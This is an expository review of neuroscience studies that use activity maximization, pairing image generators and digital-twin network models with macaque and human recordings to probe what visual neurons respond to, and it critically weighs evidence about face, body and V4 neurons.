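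To see what the generator produces without guidance from a neuron, Rose and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each final code and generated images from the result. A network trained to label parts of scenes detected mostly plants in these shuffled images, and it detected animals significantly more often in the evolved ones. The generator's own tendencies therefore can't fully explain the animal features. The evolved images were also simpler than the shuffled ones, and much simpler than typical photographs, as measured by how far they could be compressed.

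Rose and colleagues also let the monkeys look freely at 5,223 photographs and cropped the patch where each monkey looked first. The evolved images resembled these patches slightly more than patches the monkeys had not looked at (an average similarity of about 0.47 against 0.42, measured with AlexNet's features). Rose and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent features that matter to the animal. The result fits that conclusion, but it would also arise if monkeys look at animals for other reasons and IT neurons happen to respond to animal-like shapes.

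### Preferring a category without encoding it

*What do neurons really want?* (Kreiman, 2019), a chapter by a co-author of the Ponce study, begins by pointing out that neurons don't want anything. It argues that an IT neuron doesn't necessarily represent monkeys just because it fires most for photographs of monkeys and produces a vaguely monkey-like image, however consistent the preference.

The question is whether neurons encode semantic information, which for Kreiman means information about meaning beyond how a thing looks. A tennis ball looks more like a lemon than like a tennis racket, but a system that encodes meaning should treat the ball and the racket as related.

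Kreiman trained a small network to sort photographs into six categories: biological cells, Labradors, fire ants, sports cars, roses and ice. It got 78 per cent right. He then showed the network human faces and houses, which were not among its categories, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart using only the activity of the six output units. The classifier was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

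The sports-car unit separated faces from houses best, better even than the Labrador unit, although dogs have faces. Its average activity was 0.47 for faces, −1.54 for houses and 4.59 for sports cars. A neuroscientist who had recorded from this unit using only pictures of faces and houses might well have called it a face neuron. To rule out training on dogs as the explanation, Kreiman trained a second network only on desks and fried rice, and the activity of its two units still separated faces from houses 73 per cent of the time.

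These units respond to shapes and colours that are more common in one set of photographs than in the other. Almost any visual feature differs on average between faces and houses, so a preference for one over the other is weak evidence that a neuron encodes meaning. Kreiman proposes using such networks as a null hypothesis, so that researchers credit a neuron with semantic information only if it makes distinctions that these networks can't explain.

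In his last example, he used activity maximization to generate an image that excited AlexNet's Labrador output unit more than any of 1,846 Labrador photographs did. The image shows distorted, sketchy patches that look somewhat like Labradors. A similar image for the desk unit looks even less like a desk. So even when a unit is trained to detect a category, the category's name does not predict which stimulus excites the unit most.

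Kreiman accepts that his networks are much simpler than a brain, and that showing a preference can arise without meaning doesn't show that meaning is absent from IT. His null hypothesis also depends on which networks are included. A network trained to match images with text might group tennis balls with rackets, and a neuron that did the same would fail his test for semantic encoding only because a better network existed.

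### Do images evolved from face neurons look like faces?

If face neurons respond to visual features that usually accompany faces, some images that don't look like faces should excite them as much as faces do. *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (Bardon, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports a search for such images. Kreiman was one of the study's senior authors.

They classified neurons by a selectivity index,

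$$\text{FSI} = \frac{r_f - r_n}{r_f + r_n}$$

where $r_f$ and $r_n$ are the average firing rates for faces and for other objects, after subtracting the background rate. Face neurons were those in the central part of IT with an index above 0.5, which means that faces produce more than three times as much firing as other objects. (The index exceeds 1 if objects push firing below the background rate.) They left out neurons in PIT because many of those with a high index are known to respond to a single eye. Non-face neurons had an index below zero.

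The study used 39 images evolved from face neurons in four monkeys and 47 from non-face neurons in five monkeys. The images evolved from face neurons activated those neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did. At one site, the evolved images produced 64 spikes per second above background, while human faces produced 26 and monkey faces 18.

Bardon and colleagues then asked people online what they saw, in six experiments that became increasingly specific about faces. Each image got at least 25 responses. In most experiments, images appeared for a fifth of a second, and the researchers never defined "face".

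In the first experiment, people described each image in one word. The most common word for images from face neurons was "monkey", at 14 per cent, and "face" made up only about 4 per cent. For images from non-face neurons, the most common word was "bird", while "monkey" made up 3 per cent and "face" 2 per cent.

In the second experiment, people chose from five category labels. When "face" was among them, they chose it for 44 per cent of face-neuron images, 27 per cent of non-face-neuron images and 97 per cent of face photographs. In the third experiment, people saw an evolved image between two photographs and picked the photograph that was more similar to it. They picked a face over the alternative 68 per cent of the time for face-neuron images and 56 per cent of the time for non-face-neuron images. For face-neuron images, they picked a dog over the alternative slightly more often than a face,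 70 per cent of the time.

In the fourth experiment, people had to click on the mouth. The assumption was that they would agree on its location only if they saw a face. In the fifth, they said whether the image contained a face, and in the sixth, they rated its "faceness" from 1 to 5.

| | Face photos | Faces redrawn by the generator | Face-neuron images | Non-face-neuron images | Photos of other objects |
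|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of clicks on "the mouth" (0 = everyone agrees) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| "Yes, there is a face" | 94% | 84% | 19% | 11% | 5% |
| Average faceness rating | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The generator can't produce realistic photographs, so people might fail to see a face in an evolved image because the generator renders faces badly. As a control, Bardon and colleagues took ten photographs of faces and searched for the codes whose images matched them most closely, pixel by pixel. People saw a face in 84 per cent of the resulting images. The generator can therefore produce a recognizable face, but most of the searches on face neurons didn't lead to one.

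The control also gives a rough idea of how much the generator's style matters. On the yes-or-no question, redrawing a face lowers the score by 10 percentage points, and the evolved images score another 65 points lower. On the rating scale, redrawing lowers the score by 1.8 points, and the evolved images score another 1.5 points lower. So the style explains little of the drop on the yes-or-no question and about half of it on the rating scale. The yes-or-no question tests more directly whether people saw a face, but the evolved images also scored clearly below the redrawn faces on the rating scale.

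The redrawn faces came from a different kind of search, which had a photograph to aim for, so they don't show whether the genetic algorithm can find faces when a neuron responds to them best. Ponce and colleagues had tested something close to this with artificial "neurons" whose activity rose as the image came closer to a chosen target. The targets included a monkey's face, and the genetic algorithm found images similar to them. Those artificial neurons had no noise, so the test was easier than a real recording.

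The conclusion also doesn't depend on finding the image that excites the neuron most. If a face neuron fires as strongly for one image that isn't a face as it does for faces, then a strong response doesn't require a face. Activity-maximization images are more useful as counterexamples of this kind than as pictures of what a neuron detects, because we can see that the label "face" doesn't fit without knowing which features the image contains.

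### The remaining resemblance, and the viewers

The images from face neurons looked slightly more like faces than those from non-face neurons. The difference was statistically significant in most of the experiments, and it held up when Bardon and colleagues relaxed their criteria to include more neurons. The same generator produced both sets of images and the same viewers scored them, so people's tendency to see faces everywhere should raise both sets' scores equally and can't explain the difference.

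The features that face neurons respond to are therefore related to faces. Bardon and colleagues also found this relationship in the neurons' responses to natural images. They collected faceness ratings for 131 more pictures, including monkeys, other animals and face-like objects such as a jack-o'-lantern. Face neurons generally fired more for pictures with higher ratings, with an average correlation of 0.44, compared with −0.07 for non-face neurons. Even among pictures of ordinary objects, the more face-selective a neuron was, the more strongly its firing correlated with the ratings. The evolved images, however, got low ratings but produced some of the highest firing rates.

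A person who had seen only the natural images would have concluded that these neurons fire more for more face-like pictures. That rule works fairly well for photographs but fails for the evolved images, and someone who had seen only the evolved images would have had trouble inferring it.

The most serious caveat is that people judged images evolved from monkey neurons, and a monkey might see a face where a person sees a brown smear. The most common description was "monkey", and the first five experiments deliberately included no monkey faces for comparison. But in the sixth, people gave monkey faces an average of at least 3 out of 5, so the evolved images, at 1.6, don't look like ordinary monkey faces to people.

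Finding out what the monkeys see is difficult. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* discusses this problem for photographs of objects that look like faces to people. Monkeys tend to look at such objects, but they also look at small round parts of objects when there is no illusory face, so where a monkey looks doesn't show whether it sees a face. In this study, the individual parts of the objects accounted for most of the face cells' responses, which agrees with Bardon and colleagues' account.

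*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face-selective neurons in two macaques also responded to places where a face ought to be, such as above a body, even when something else was there. The responses could reflect knowledge of how bodies are arranged, or they could be another learned visual association, since faces nearly always appear above bodies in what a monkey sees. Either way, an explanation that lists only the features inside a face would leave out a cause of the firing.

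Bardon and colleagues add that meaning could depend on the joint activity of many neurons, even if no single neuron encodes it. They also distinguish what a neuron responds to from its function. A smoke alarm's function is to detect fires, even if burnt toast also sets it off. Similarly, face neurons may well serve to detect faces, and testing that would require changing the neurons' activity and observing the effect on the monkey's behaviour.

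### Finding the features that objects share with bodies

Bardon and colleagues showed that "face" is the wrong description but could not supply the right one. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the features that excite neurons that respond mostly to bodies. They asked why some ordinary objects also excite these neurons, using real pictures of objects instead of synthetic ones.

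The researchers recorded from two body-selective regions in macaques while showing the animals 475 images of a computer-generated monkey in many poses. Their method then has three steps.

The first step is to pass each image through a trained network to get a list of feature activities $a_i$, then fit a weight $w_i$ for each feature so that the sum $\sum_i w_i a_i$ predicts the firing at one recording site. The weights are fitted only to responses to images of bodies, so the model can't learn anything specific to objects.

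In the second step, they take an object that excites the site strongly and look for the body image that is most similar to it in the features that matter. The similarity between the object and a body image is

$$s = \sum_i \beta_i, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{(w_i a_i^{\text{object}})(w_i a_i^{\text{body}})}{\lVert w \odot a^{\text{object}} \rVert \, \lVert w \odot a^{\text{body}} \rVert}$$

where $w \odot a$ is the list of all the products $w_i a_i$, and the double bars give its length. A feature adds much to $s$ only if it is active in both images and has a large weight.

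In the third step, they use backpropagation to find the pixels that affect each feature. They add up the resulting maps, weighting each by $\beta_i$, and lay the total over both images. The viewer sees an object and a monkey side by side, with the corresponding parts highlighted.

Lappe and colleagues first tested the models by using them to choose, from 6,857 objects, the ones that should excite each site most and least. They then showed these objects to the monkeys. Predicted and actual firing were significantly correlated at 94 per cent of sites in one region and 95 per cent in the other. Choosing extreme cases makes a correlation easier to find, but the models had been trained only on bodies, so the same features must account for part of the response to both bodies and objects.

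Studies disagree on whether this holds for faces. Lappe and colleagues cite work by Vinken and colleagues, who trained models only on pictures without faces and could then predict how face cells respond to faces. But *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) found that the combination of features that best predicted a face cell's firing was similar for objects and faces only at first. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the two combinations diverged and became unrelated. Ponce and colleagues counted spikes from 70 to 200 milliseconds, so for face cells their search may have maximized the sum of two different kinds of response, which a single image can't reveal.

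For the body-selective sites, most of the highlighted regions corresponded to parts of a body. Long parts of objects matched arms and shoulders, and other parts matched tails, heads or torsos. Some sites responded to compact, stubby objects, which matched crouching monkeys. The same object could match a leg at one site and a torso at another. These descriptions are more specific than "body neuron", and they explain why an object with no body can produce a strong response.

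The maps are easy to read, which is a reason to check them carefully. Lappe and colleagues displayed sites where the model predicted the responses to objects well, and chose examples to cover a wide range of features. Because $\beta_i$ also includes the square of the weight, the maps highlight shared features that lower the predicted firing as well as those that raise it. For some objects that strongly excited a site, the method found no body with shared features. The map is then faint, so the viewer can at least tell that it offers no explanation.

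All of this describes the model's features, and the neuron may depend on something else that usually occurs with them. Lappe and colleagues suggest showing the monkey the highlighted fragments by themselves. If a site responds to an arm-like part of an object, it should keep firing when only that part is shown, and fire less when the rest of the object is shown without it.

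## One neuron, two image generators, two different pictures

Ponce and colleagues used a single generator for all the images they evolved from monkey neurons, so when the result was a brown blob with dark spots, its vagueness could have come from either the neuron or the generator. To address this, Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once on the same recording site, each with its own generator. In PIT, the two searches often ended with very different pictures that excited the site about equally.

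An activity-maximization image made with a generator $G$ is

$$x_G = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\max_z f(G(z))$$

where $z$ is the generator's code and $f$ is the firing at the site. With two generators, $f$ stays the same and $G$ changes, so the two pictures can differ even if both searches work perfectly.

### What each generator can produce

DeePSim, the generator from the earlier monkey experiments, makes each image from a code of 4,096 numbers, though about 500 directions account for nearly all the variation in its images. Most of the images look like textures and contain no complete object. BigGAN, trained on ImageNet photographs, produces realistic pictures of objects from 256 numbers. Half determine the kind of object, and the other half vary things like pose and size. On a standard measure of distance from ImageNet photographs, BigGAN's images score about 10, DeePSim's 197 and white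 noise 416.

BigGAN makes realistic images, but it can produce a narrower range of them than DeePSim. Wang and Ponce took 101 photographs and searched both generators for the codes that best reproduced each one. The typical correlation between the pixels of photograph and copy was 0.89 for DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN. BigGAN often matched the overall colour but put a single human-like figure in the middle, whatever the photograph showed.

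### Two searches in one session

Each session used one recording site in V1, V4 or PIT of an awake macaque. Both searches used the same evolutionary algorithm, with a step size suited to each generator. Images from the two searches appeared in random order. Each image's score was the site's average firing between 50 and 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, and the next images in each search were based only on the scores from that search.

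Mixing the images matters because an electrode's signal can drift and a monkey can lose interest. If the searches had run one after the other, either change could have weakened responses in the second search, regardless of the generator. Wang and Ponce collected 170 paired searches and removed those with unstable recordings or fewer than 15 generations, which left 154 (90 from one monkey and 64 from the other).

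The 154 sessions came from 87 electrode locations, some used several times, and most recordings combined the activity of several neighbouring cells, so the sessions don't represent 154 separate neurons. The statistical tests treat each session as independent, so they probably make the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

### Success in V1, V4 and PIT

Wang and Ponce counted a search as successful if firing in two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two (P < 0.01).

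| Area | Sessions | DeePSim succeeded | BigGAN succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| V4 | 38 | 37 (97%) | 20 (53%) |
| PIT | 106 | 67 (63%) | 65 (61%) |

Choosing the best pair of generations raises the probability of success by chance above one in a hundred, but the pattern across areas also held with the last two generations.

BigGAN's first images evoked more firing than DeePSim's in all three areas, but in V1 the search couldn't improve on them, which is why BigGAN has a zero there. This is probably because a V1 neuron needs an edge at a particular place and angle, and BigGAN's code mostly changes which object appears and how it is posed, so it is hard to adjust a single edge. In V1 and V4, DeePSim's images caught up within a few generations and ended up evoking stronger responses.

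In PIT, the two searches were about equally successful and tended to succeed or fail together, probably in part because some sites gave cleaner signals than others. When both succeeded, the BigGAN search was faster, taking about 18 generations to reach 80 per cent of its total rise in firing, compared with 22 for DeePSim.

One objection is that these differences mostly reflect how easy each generator is to search, rather than properties of the neurons. Wang and Ponce reply that DeePSim should then have done better in every area, whereas its advantage disappeared in PIT. This is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection. But the two generators differ in architecture, training and the features they represent, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered. The labels "texture" and "object" leave out many of them.

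In artificial units, by contrast, DeePSim produced higher activity than BigGAN in every layer of every network tested, including the output layer of networks trained to recognize the same ImageNet classes that BigGAN was trained to produce. The gap was smaller in deeper layers, as it was in later areas of the brain. BigGAN's realistic pictures therefore left the units further from their maximum activity than DeePSim's vaguer ones did.

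### A brown surface and a bird on grass

At one PIT site, the DeePSim search started from shapeless textures and ended with a brown curved surface. The BigGAN search started from something like an alpaca and ended with a bird-like creature on grass. Over the last two generations, the site's firing did not differ significantly between the two sets of images (P = 0.33).

Someone might reasonably call this a bird site after seeing only the BigGAN picture, but probably wouldn't think of an animal after seeing only the DeePSim one. Wang and Ponce point out that the bird's neck has a curved edge like the one in the brown surface. If the site responds to that edge, the beak and the grass may be there only because BigGAN can't produce an isolated curved edge.

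Across the 61 PIT sessions in which both searches succeeded by a looser criterion (P < 0.05), the final response averaged 0.821 for DeePSim and 0.820 for BigGAN. Responses are scaled so that 1 is the highest average response that any generation evoked at that site in either search. In V4, the corresponding averages were 0.898 for DeePSim and 0.784 for BigGAN. Because the PIT averages are nearly equal, response strength gives no general reason to treat one generator's picture as the true one. Individual sites may still have responded more to one picture than the other, since sites that favoured DeePSim could have balanced sites that favoured BigGAN.

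### Testing for a shared feature

A curved edge is easy to find in two pictures once someone has suggested it, so Wang and Ponce looked for shared features with several automatic measures. The first asks where in the image the important content lies:

1. Pass all the images from a search through AlexNet, whose last convolutional layer describes each of 13 × 13 positions with a list of features.
2. At each position, fit a weighted sum of the features that predicts the site's firing.
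3. Record how well each position predicts the firing. The resulting grid, or mask, is high where the image content goes with the response.
4. Correlate the DeePSim mask with the BigGAN mask.

The median correlation was 0.13 for two masks from the same site and 0.004 for masks from different sites. The difference is statistically significant (P = 6 × 10⁻⁷) but small. With a correlation of 0.13, one mask accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the other. The ranges largely overlapped, from −0.18 to 0.60 for the same site and from −0.43 to 0.52 for different sites.

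The masks also show only where the important content is. Both searches at a site use the same receptive field, so their masks could agree a little even if the pictures had no feature in common. Another test compared the fitted weights, which depend on the kind of feature. The median correlation was 0.034 for searches at the same site and 0.003 for searches at randomly chosen sites.

Wang and Ponce also compared the final pictures directly, using the features of a network trained to resist adversarial changes. The average similarity was 0.414 for pictures from the same session and 0.397 for pictures from different sessions, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 in both groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random same-session pair would be more alike than a random different-session pair only about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

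Even this small difference is hard to interpret. The 23,562 unmatched pairs are all the combinations of two different sessions (154 × 153), so many of them combine a V1 picture with a PIT picture. Some of the extra similarity within matched pairs could therefore come from sharing an area rather than a site. But the unmatched pairs also include different sessions at the same site, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

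Noisy firing probably weakens all these measures, but it can't fully explain why the pictures differ. Artificial units have no noise, and their pictures were still less alike across the two generators than across repeated searches with one generator.

### Unrelated preferences or a shared motif

Such different pictures might excite one site equally because the site responds to unrelated things, as a mixed unit does, and each search found one of them. Or the site might respond to a small local feature, such as a curved edge, that both generators can produce within very different scenes.

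Wang and Ponce favour the second explanation, concluding that PIT neurons respond to local features that recur in many objects. Pictures from the same site were more alike than expected by chance on every measure, and the similarity was concentrated in small patches. This would also explain why one neuron can respond strongly to photographs of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. They accept that unrelated features may still drive a site during some parts of its response.

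The measurements support a shared feature on average, but they are too weak to establish one at any particular site, including the site with the bird. A site could also respond to both a shared edge and something unrelated. When an electrode picks up several cells, one could respond more to the brown surface and another to the bird, although neighbouring cells often respond to similar things.

Changing the pictures would directly test whether the curved edge matters. If it does, the site should respond strongly to the bird's neck alone, and should fire less when the neck is straightened while the rest of the bird stays the same. Wang and Ponce did not report such a test, so the curved edge is still a hypothesis, based on comparing two pictures. It is more specific than "bird", and would have been less clear from either picture alone.

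### Early and late responses in PIT

The final responses in PIT were equal in size but differed in timing. Wang and Ponce divided the response into 10-millisecond steps and found that DeePSim's images evoked more firing from 50 to 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, while BigGAN's evoked more from 110 milliseconds onwards. These differences roughly cancelled in the average that the searches maximized. In V4, DeePSim's images evoked more firing up to 110 milliseconds, and after that the responses were similar.

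What the search maximizes therefore depends on the time window in which spikes are counted. Counting only the first 40 milliseconds of the PIT response would probably have favoured DeePSim's images, and counting only the later part would have favoured BigGAN's.

Across the 87 sessions in which both searches succeeded, the two pictures looked more alike when the responses to them rose and fell in a similar way (a correlation of −0.29 between image similarity and the difference in time course). The difference in average firing rate didn't predict similarity. Two pictures with the same score may therefore excite a site in different ways, though the difference in time course explains less than 10 per cent of the variation in similarity.

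An image that maximizes a V4 neuron's activity also doesn't show what suppresses it. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) found in *A Tale of Two Tails* that suppressive images can push a neuron's firing below its rate for a blank grey screen, and that people predicting V4 neurons' responses relied on both suppressive and exciting images.

### How firing changes around the picture

Researchers can also learn more from an activity-maximization image by changing it gradually and measuring how the neuron's firing changes. In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (2022), Wang and Ponce did this around images that strongly excited neurons. Firing peaked near the optimized image and fell off smoothly in a bell shape. They concluded that visual neurons are better understood as signalling an image's distance from a prototype, the image at the peak.

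For the 2026 paper, they repeated this with BigGAN in four monkeys. They started from the final code $z^*$ and moved along one direction $v$ at a time, measuring

$$r(\alpha) = f(G(z^* + \alpha v))$$

for nine values of $\alpha$. They chose these values so that the images changed by about the same visible amount in every direction.

After searches that had raised firing strongly, 342 of 660 directions had a significant effect on the response. Of these, 52 per cent gave a bell-shaped curve and 12 per cent gave a ramp, in which firing kept rising from one end to the other. After weaker searches, only 103 of 436 directions did, and of these, 25 per cent gave bell-shaped curves and 36 per cent gave ramps.

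The same neuron can therefore appear to have an ideal stimulus or to prefer ever more of some feature, depending on where the researcher starts. This may help explain why other studies have found ramp-shaped tuning in face neurons. The bell-shaped tuning curves are less surprising, because any smooth function falls away on both sides of a peak. They confirm that a search ended near a local maximum, but only among images that BigGAN can produce. If a neuron signals distance from a prototype, the prototype that researchers find also depends on the generator, as it did for the bird and the brown surface.

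Even after strong searches, almost half of the directions had no significant effect on the neuron's firing. The monkeys saw each image only five to seven times, so the experiment could have missed weak effects. Still, much of what a viewer can see changing in a BigGAN picture seems to make little difference to the firing.

### Images for human brain regions, without a generator

Some researchers avoid having to choose an image generator by not using one. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow related to brain activity. Each measurement covers one voxel, in this study a cube of tissue 1.8 millimetres wide that contains a very large number of neurons.

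They trained one network from scratch for each of four brain regions, using four people's responses to about 35,000 photographs. For new photographs, the predictions reached about 65 per cent of the maximum accuracy possible given the noise in the scans. They then ran gradient ascent on the pixels, starting from noise, to maximize the predicted response of single voxels. The images for the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, contained face-like arrangements of large and small circles. Those for a body-selective region had long curved shapes, those for a word-selective region had strokes like parts of letters, and those for a place-selective region looked like windows.

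Using generators with the same models gave pictures that were easier to understand. Khosla and Wehbe accept both approaches but mention an earlier study by Gu and colleagues in which a generator's images for the face area often showed dogs. ImageNet has 120 classes of dog and none for people. The dogs could have come from the generator, from a response model that also relied on ImageNet, or from a real response to dogs' faces, and we can't tell which from the pictures.

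Khosla and Wehbe call their search unconstrained, but it still had an image prior, because they used random transformations like those Olah and colleagues used for InceptionV1. The picture also depends on the photographs used to train the model. When they retrained the face-area model without any photographs of people, the example images showed concentric circles. Yet "head" was still the best-matching concept for 1,935 of the model's voxels, compared with 2,192 before. Someone who saw only circles would have been unlikely to guess that the model responded so well to heads. (The retrained model also had only half as many photographs to learn from, which may have made its pictures simpler.)

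Khosla and Wehbe used existing scans and didn't show anyone the optimized images in a scanner. Shinkle and Lescroart did so in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025). They predicted fMRI responses from the features of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, and made images for five whole regions without a generator. In both participants, four of the five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for the other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one participant but only in the face area for the other. In a second experiment, they made images from four people's data and showed them to four other people. The effect was significant in three regions.

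These results show that the images activate their intended regions in real brains, and that this carries over between people. They don't show that the images excite a region as much as possible, because the images were compared with ones meant for other regions and not with, for example, good photographs of faces. A voxel also averages over many neurons, so the face area can produce a face-like image even if its single neurons are like those Bardon and colleagues studied, which fired strongly for images in which few people saw a face.

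### Diffusion models as generators

Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture through many small steps, have largely replaced generators like BigGAN, and researchers have begun to use them for activity maximization too. Khosla and Wehbe describe one approach for human brain regions, in which the gradient of the predicted brain response directly guides these steps. This removes the need to search for a good code before generating the image.

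The pictures can be very realistic. This makes the problem with the bird on grass worse, because whatever the model adds around the feature will look as convincing as the feature itself.

Wang and Ponce recommend trying diffusion models on neurons, but they want researchers choosing a generator to consider, besides image quality, how many numbers the search has to adjust, whether small changes to those numbers produce small changes in the image, and how well the generator's typical images suit what is already known about the neurons. They also advise using several generators in the same experiment, which makes researchers less likely to mistake one generator's tendencies for a property of the neuron. A diffusion model and DeePSim would be a more useful pair for this than a diffusion model and BigGAN. Diffusion models and BigGAN both fill in the rest of an object, so they could both produce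 a bird when the neuron responds only to the curve of its neck.

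## Images designed with a computer model of each V4 neuron

With a digital twin, a computer model of a neuron, researchers can optimize an image pixel by pixel, without an image generator, and then test it on the animal. In V4, such images have made neurons fire more than photographs did. They have also raised the firing of one recording site while only slightly changing its neighbours' firing. This is the strongest evidence in favour of activity maximization, because the twin's predictions were tested in the animal and mostly held.

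### Fitting a twin and optimizing an image on it

The largest set of computer models of single V4 neurons comes from a team that recorded more than 1,200 individual neurons in two macaques at Baylor College of Medicine. In each session, a monkey saw roughly 9,000 to 12,000 greyscale photographs for 120 milliseconds each, and the team counted each neuron's spikes from 70 to 160 milliseconds after each photograph appeared.

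That is too little data to train a deep network from scratch for each neuron. The team therefore took ResNet-50, already trained to classify photographs and to resist adversarial changes, and kept its weights fixed. For neuron $n$ and image $x$, the twin's predicted response is

$$\hat r_n(x) = h\Big(b_n + \sum_k w_{nk}\,\phi_k(x, p_n)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_k(x, p_n)$ is the activity of channel $k$ in a middle layer of ResNet-50, read at position $p_n$. The function $h$ keeps the predicted response above zero. Fitting the twin means finding the position $p_n$, which corresponds to the neuron's receptive field, the weights $w_{nk}$ for 1,024 channels, and the constant $b_n$. The team chose them to minimize

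$$\sum_x \big[\hat r_n(x) - r_n(x)\log \hat r_n(x)\big]$$

plus a penalty on large weights, where $r_n(x)$ is the recorded spike count. For each image, the expression in brackets is smallest when the prediction equals the count. They fitted five twins from different random starting points and averaged their predictions.

Predicted and recorded responses had an average correlation of 0.43 on 75 photographs that were not used to fit the models. The team made images only for the 889 neurons with a correlation above 0.3.

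The search is gradient ascent from random noise, as for an artificial unit. After each step the team blurred the image slightly and kept its total contrast within a fixed limit, so these images also have an image prior, though a weaker one than a generator provides. In a later version they optimized a transparency mask along with the image. At each step the program laid the masked image over a random photograph and adjusted both image and mask to keep the predicted response high, with a penalty on opaque areas. Parts that contributed little to the response faded out. This helps the viewer see which parts of the image matter, which an ordinary activity-maximization image does not show.

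### Driving one site, and one site alone

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, tested images designed with a computer model of each V4 site in three macaques. The models used the internal activity of AlexNet. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reused the recordings, describes the 640 greyscale images used to make them. Each shows a computer-rendered object, such as a chair or a face, on an unrelated natural background.

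Bashivan and colleagues set two goals. The first, called "stretch", was to optimize an image to make one site fire as much as possible. These images drove 68 per cent of the targeted sites above the highest rate that any of the naturalistic pictures had evoked, and the typical rate was 39 per cent above that maximum.

The second goal was to drive one site while keeping activity at the others low. This is harder because neighbouring sites often have overlapping receptive fields and similar preferences, so an image that excites one tends to excite the rest. According to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, the team did this for most of the sites they tested, with little increase in activity at the surrounding ones, though Bashivan and colleagues call the control "not yet perfect".

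Success at the second goal is more informative about the twins because it requires them to capture how one site differs from another. An image could excite a site just by having strong contrast or many edges, but it should then excite the neighbours too.

In the first goal, "beyond naturally occurring levels" means only beyond the strongest response to 640 pictures of eight kinds of object, and a larger collection might have included a picture that produced a stronger one. Each site may also have combined signals from several neurons, so the complicated images may have reflected a mixture of simpler preferences.

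The Baylor team addressed both points with a closed-loop check. They recorded responses to photographs, sorted the spikes into single neurons, fitted twins, and tested the optimized images on the same neurons later that day. For comparison, they also cropped 5,000 new photographs to the outlines of each neuron's optimized images, matched the contrast, and kept the seven crops that the twin predicted would excite the neuron most.

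They tracked 55 neurons well enough to analyse, all in one monkey. On average, a neuron's own synthetic image evoked more firing than the seven competing images, and more than the images made for other neurons. Across all these stimuli, predicted and recorded responses had an average correlation of 0.61, the same as for ordinary photographs. By contrast, in the earlier search in inferotemporal cortex, a model fitted to photographs underestimated the firing for evolved images.

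The best photographic crops also looked much like the synthetic images. This makes it more plausible that a V4 neuron's peak response and its strong responses to natural images have the same cause, which a maximum alone can't establish. But some of the resemblance comes from the method, because the team used the same twin to design the synthetic images and choose the crops, and based the crops' outlines on the synthetic images. The team also tested only the six best-predicted neurons from each recording, so the result may not hold for neurons that the twins predict poorly.

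### Groups of images and their position in cortex

The team made 50 images for each of the 889 neurons, each starting from different noise. A neuron's images usually showed the same feature at different angles, sizes and positions. To compare neurons, the team trained a network to arrange the images on a two-dimensional map, placing rotated, shifted or rescaled copies of an image close together and different images apart.

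The images formed islands on the map, and a clustering program divided them into 17 groups. One group contained eye-like shapes, and others contained grids, comb-like textures, fur or curves. Of the 889 neurons, 828 belonged clearly to one group. The exact number of groups depends on the clustering program's settings, which the team chose to leave as few images as possible unassigned. A comparison that didn't use the map also supported the grouping. For all 17 groups, images from the same group produced more similar patterns of predicted activity across the whole set of twins than images from different groups.

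Several groups resemble families of units in an early layer of InceptionV1, such as those for oriented fur and for eyes and circles. The team suggests that brains and artificial networks may have developed similar features. The resemblance is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because every V4 image came from a twin built on ResNet-50, which was trained on the same kind of photographs as InceptionV1. A twin can only combine features that ResNet-50 already has. The animal tests show that the images activate the neurons, but a twin built on a very different network might have produced other images that activate them equally well.

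The groups were also related to the neurons' position in the brain. The team inserted each probe at about a right angle to the surface of the cortex, so the neurons from one session lay roughly above one another. They showed 25 laboratory members two sets of nine images, one from a single session and the other from many sessions, and asked them to pick the set whose images looked more alike. The viewers picked the single-session set 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Neurons in one session also have receptive fields in about the same place and probably of similar size, which might have helped the viewers. But images from the same session were also closer together on the map, which was designed to ignore size. This effect was significant in about half of the sessions with the most neurons and the most accurate twins.

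This fits the idea that V4 is organized in columns of neurons with similar preferences, but the team does not claim to have shown columns anatomically. Namima and colleagues recorded with denser probes and found small clusters of neurons for shape and texture but no columns.

The images worked well for comparing neurons, because a viewer can see that two images are alike without knowing what either neuron contributes to vision. The comparison led to a claim about cortex that others can test with different methods.

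### Strong control with almost invisible changes

A twin can also produce images that drive neurons but from which a viewer learns almost nothing. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, studied IT, the area beyond V4. They used a twin to find small pixel changes to ordinary photographs that would raise the firing of a chosen site and leave the firing of the other recorded sites unchanged.

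To measure success, they treated the responses of about ten sites as a list of numbers. If $\Delta$ is the change in that list between the original photograph and the altered one, and $\hat u$ is the intended direction of change, then

$$\Delta = (\hat u \cdot \Delta)\,\hat u + \Delta_\perp$$

The first term is the intended effect and $\Delta_\perp$ is the side effect. Each site's responses are measured in units of its typical variation across natural images. In four experiments on three monkeys, the intended effect was typically 2.7 units, about two and a half times the side effect on a single image.

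For one site, 50 ordinary photographs evoked between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the altered versions evoked 514 on average. People could barely see the changes. The computer models generally overestimated the effects on the monkeys' neurons, but they correctly predicted which combinations of sites would be easier to drive.

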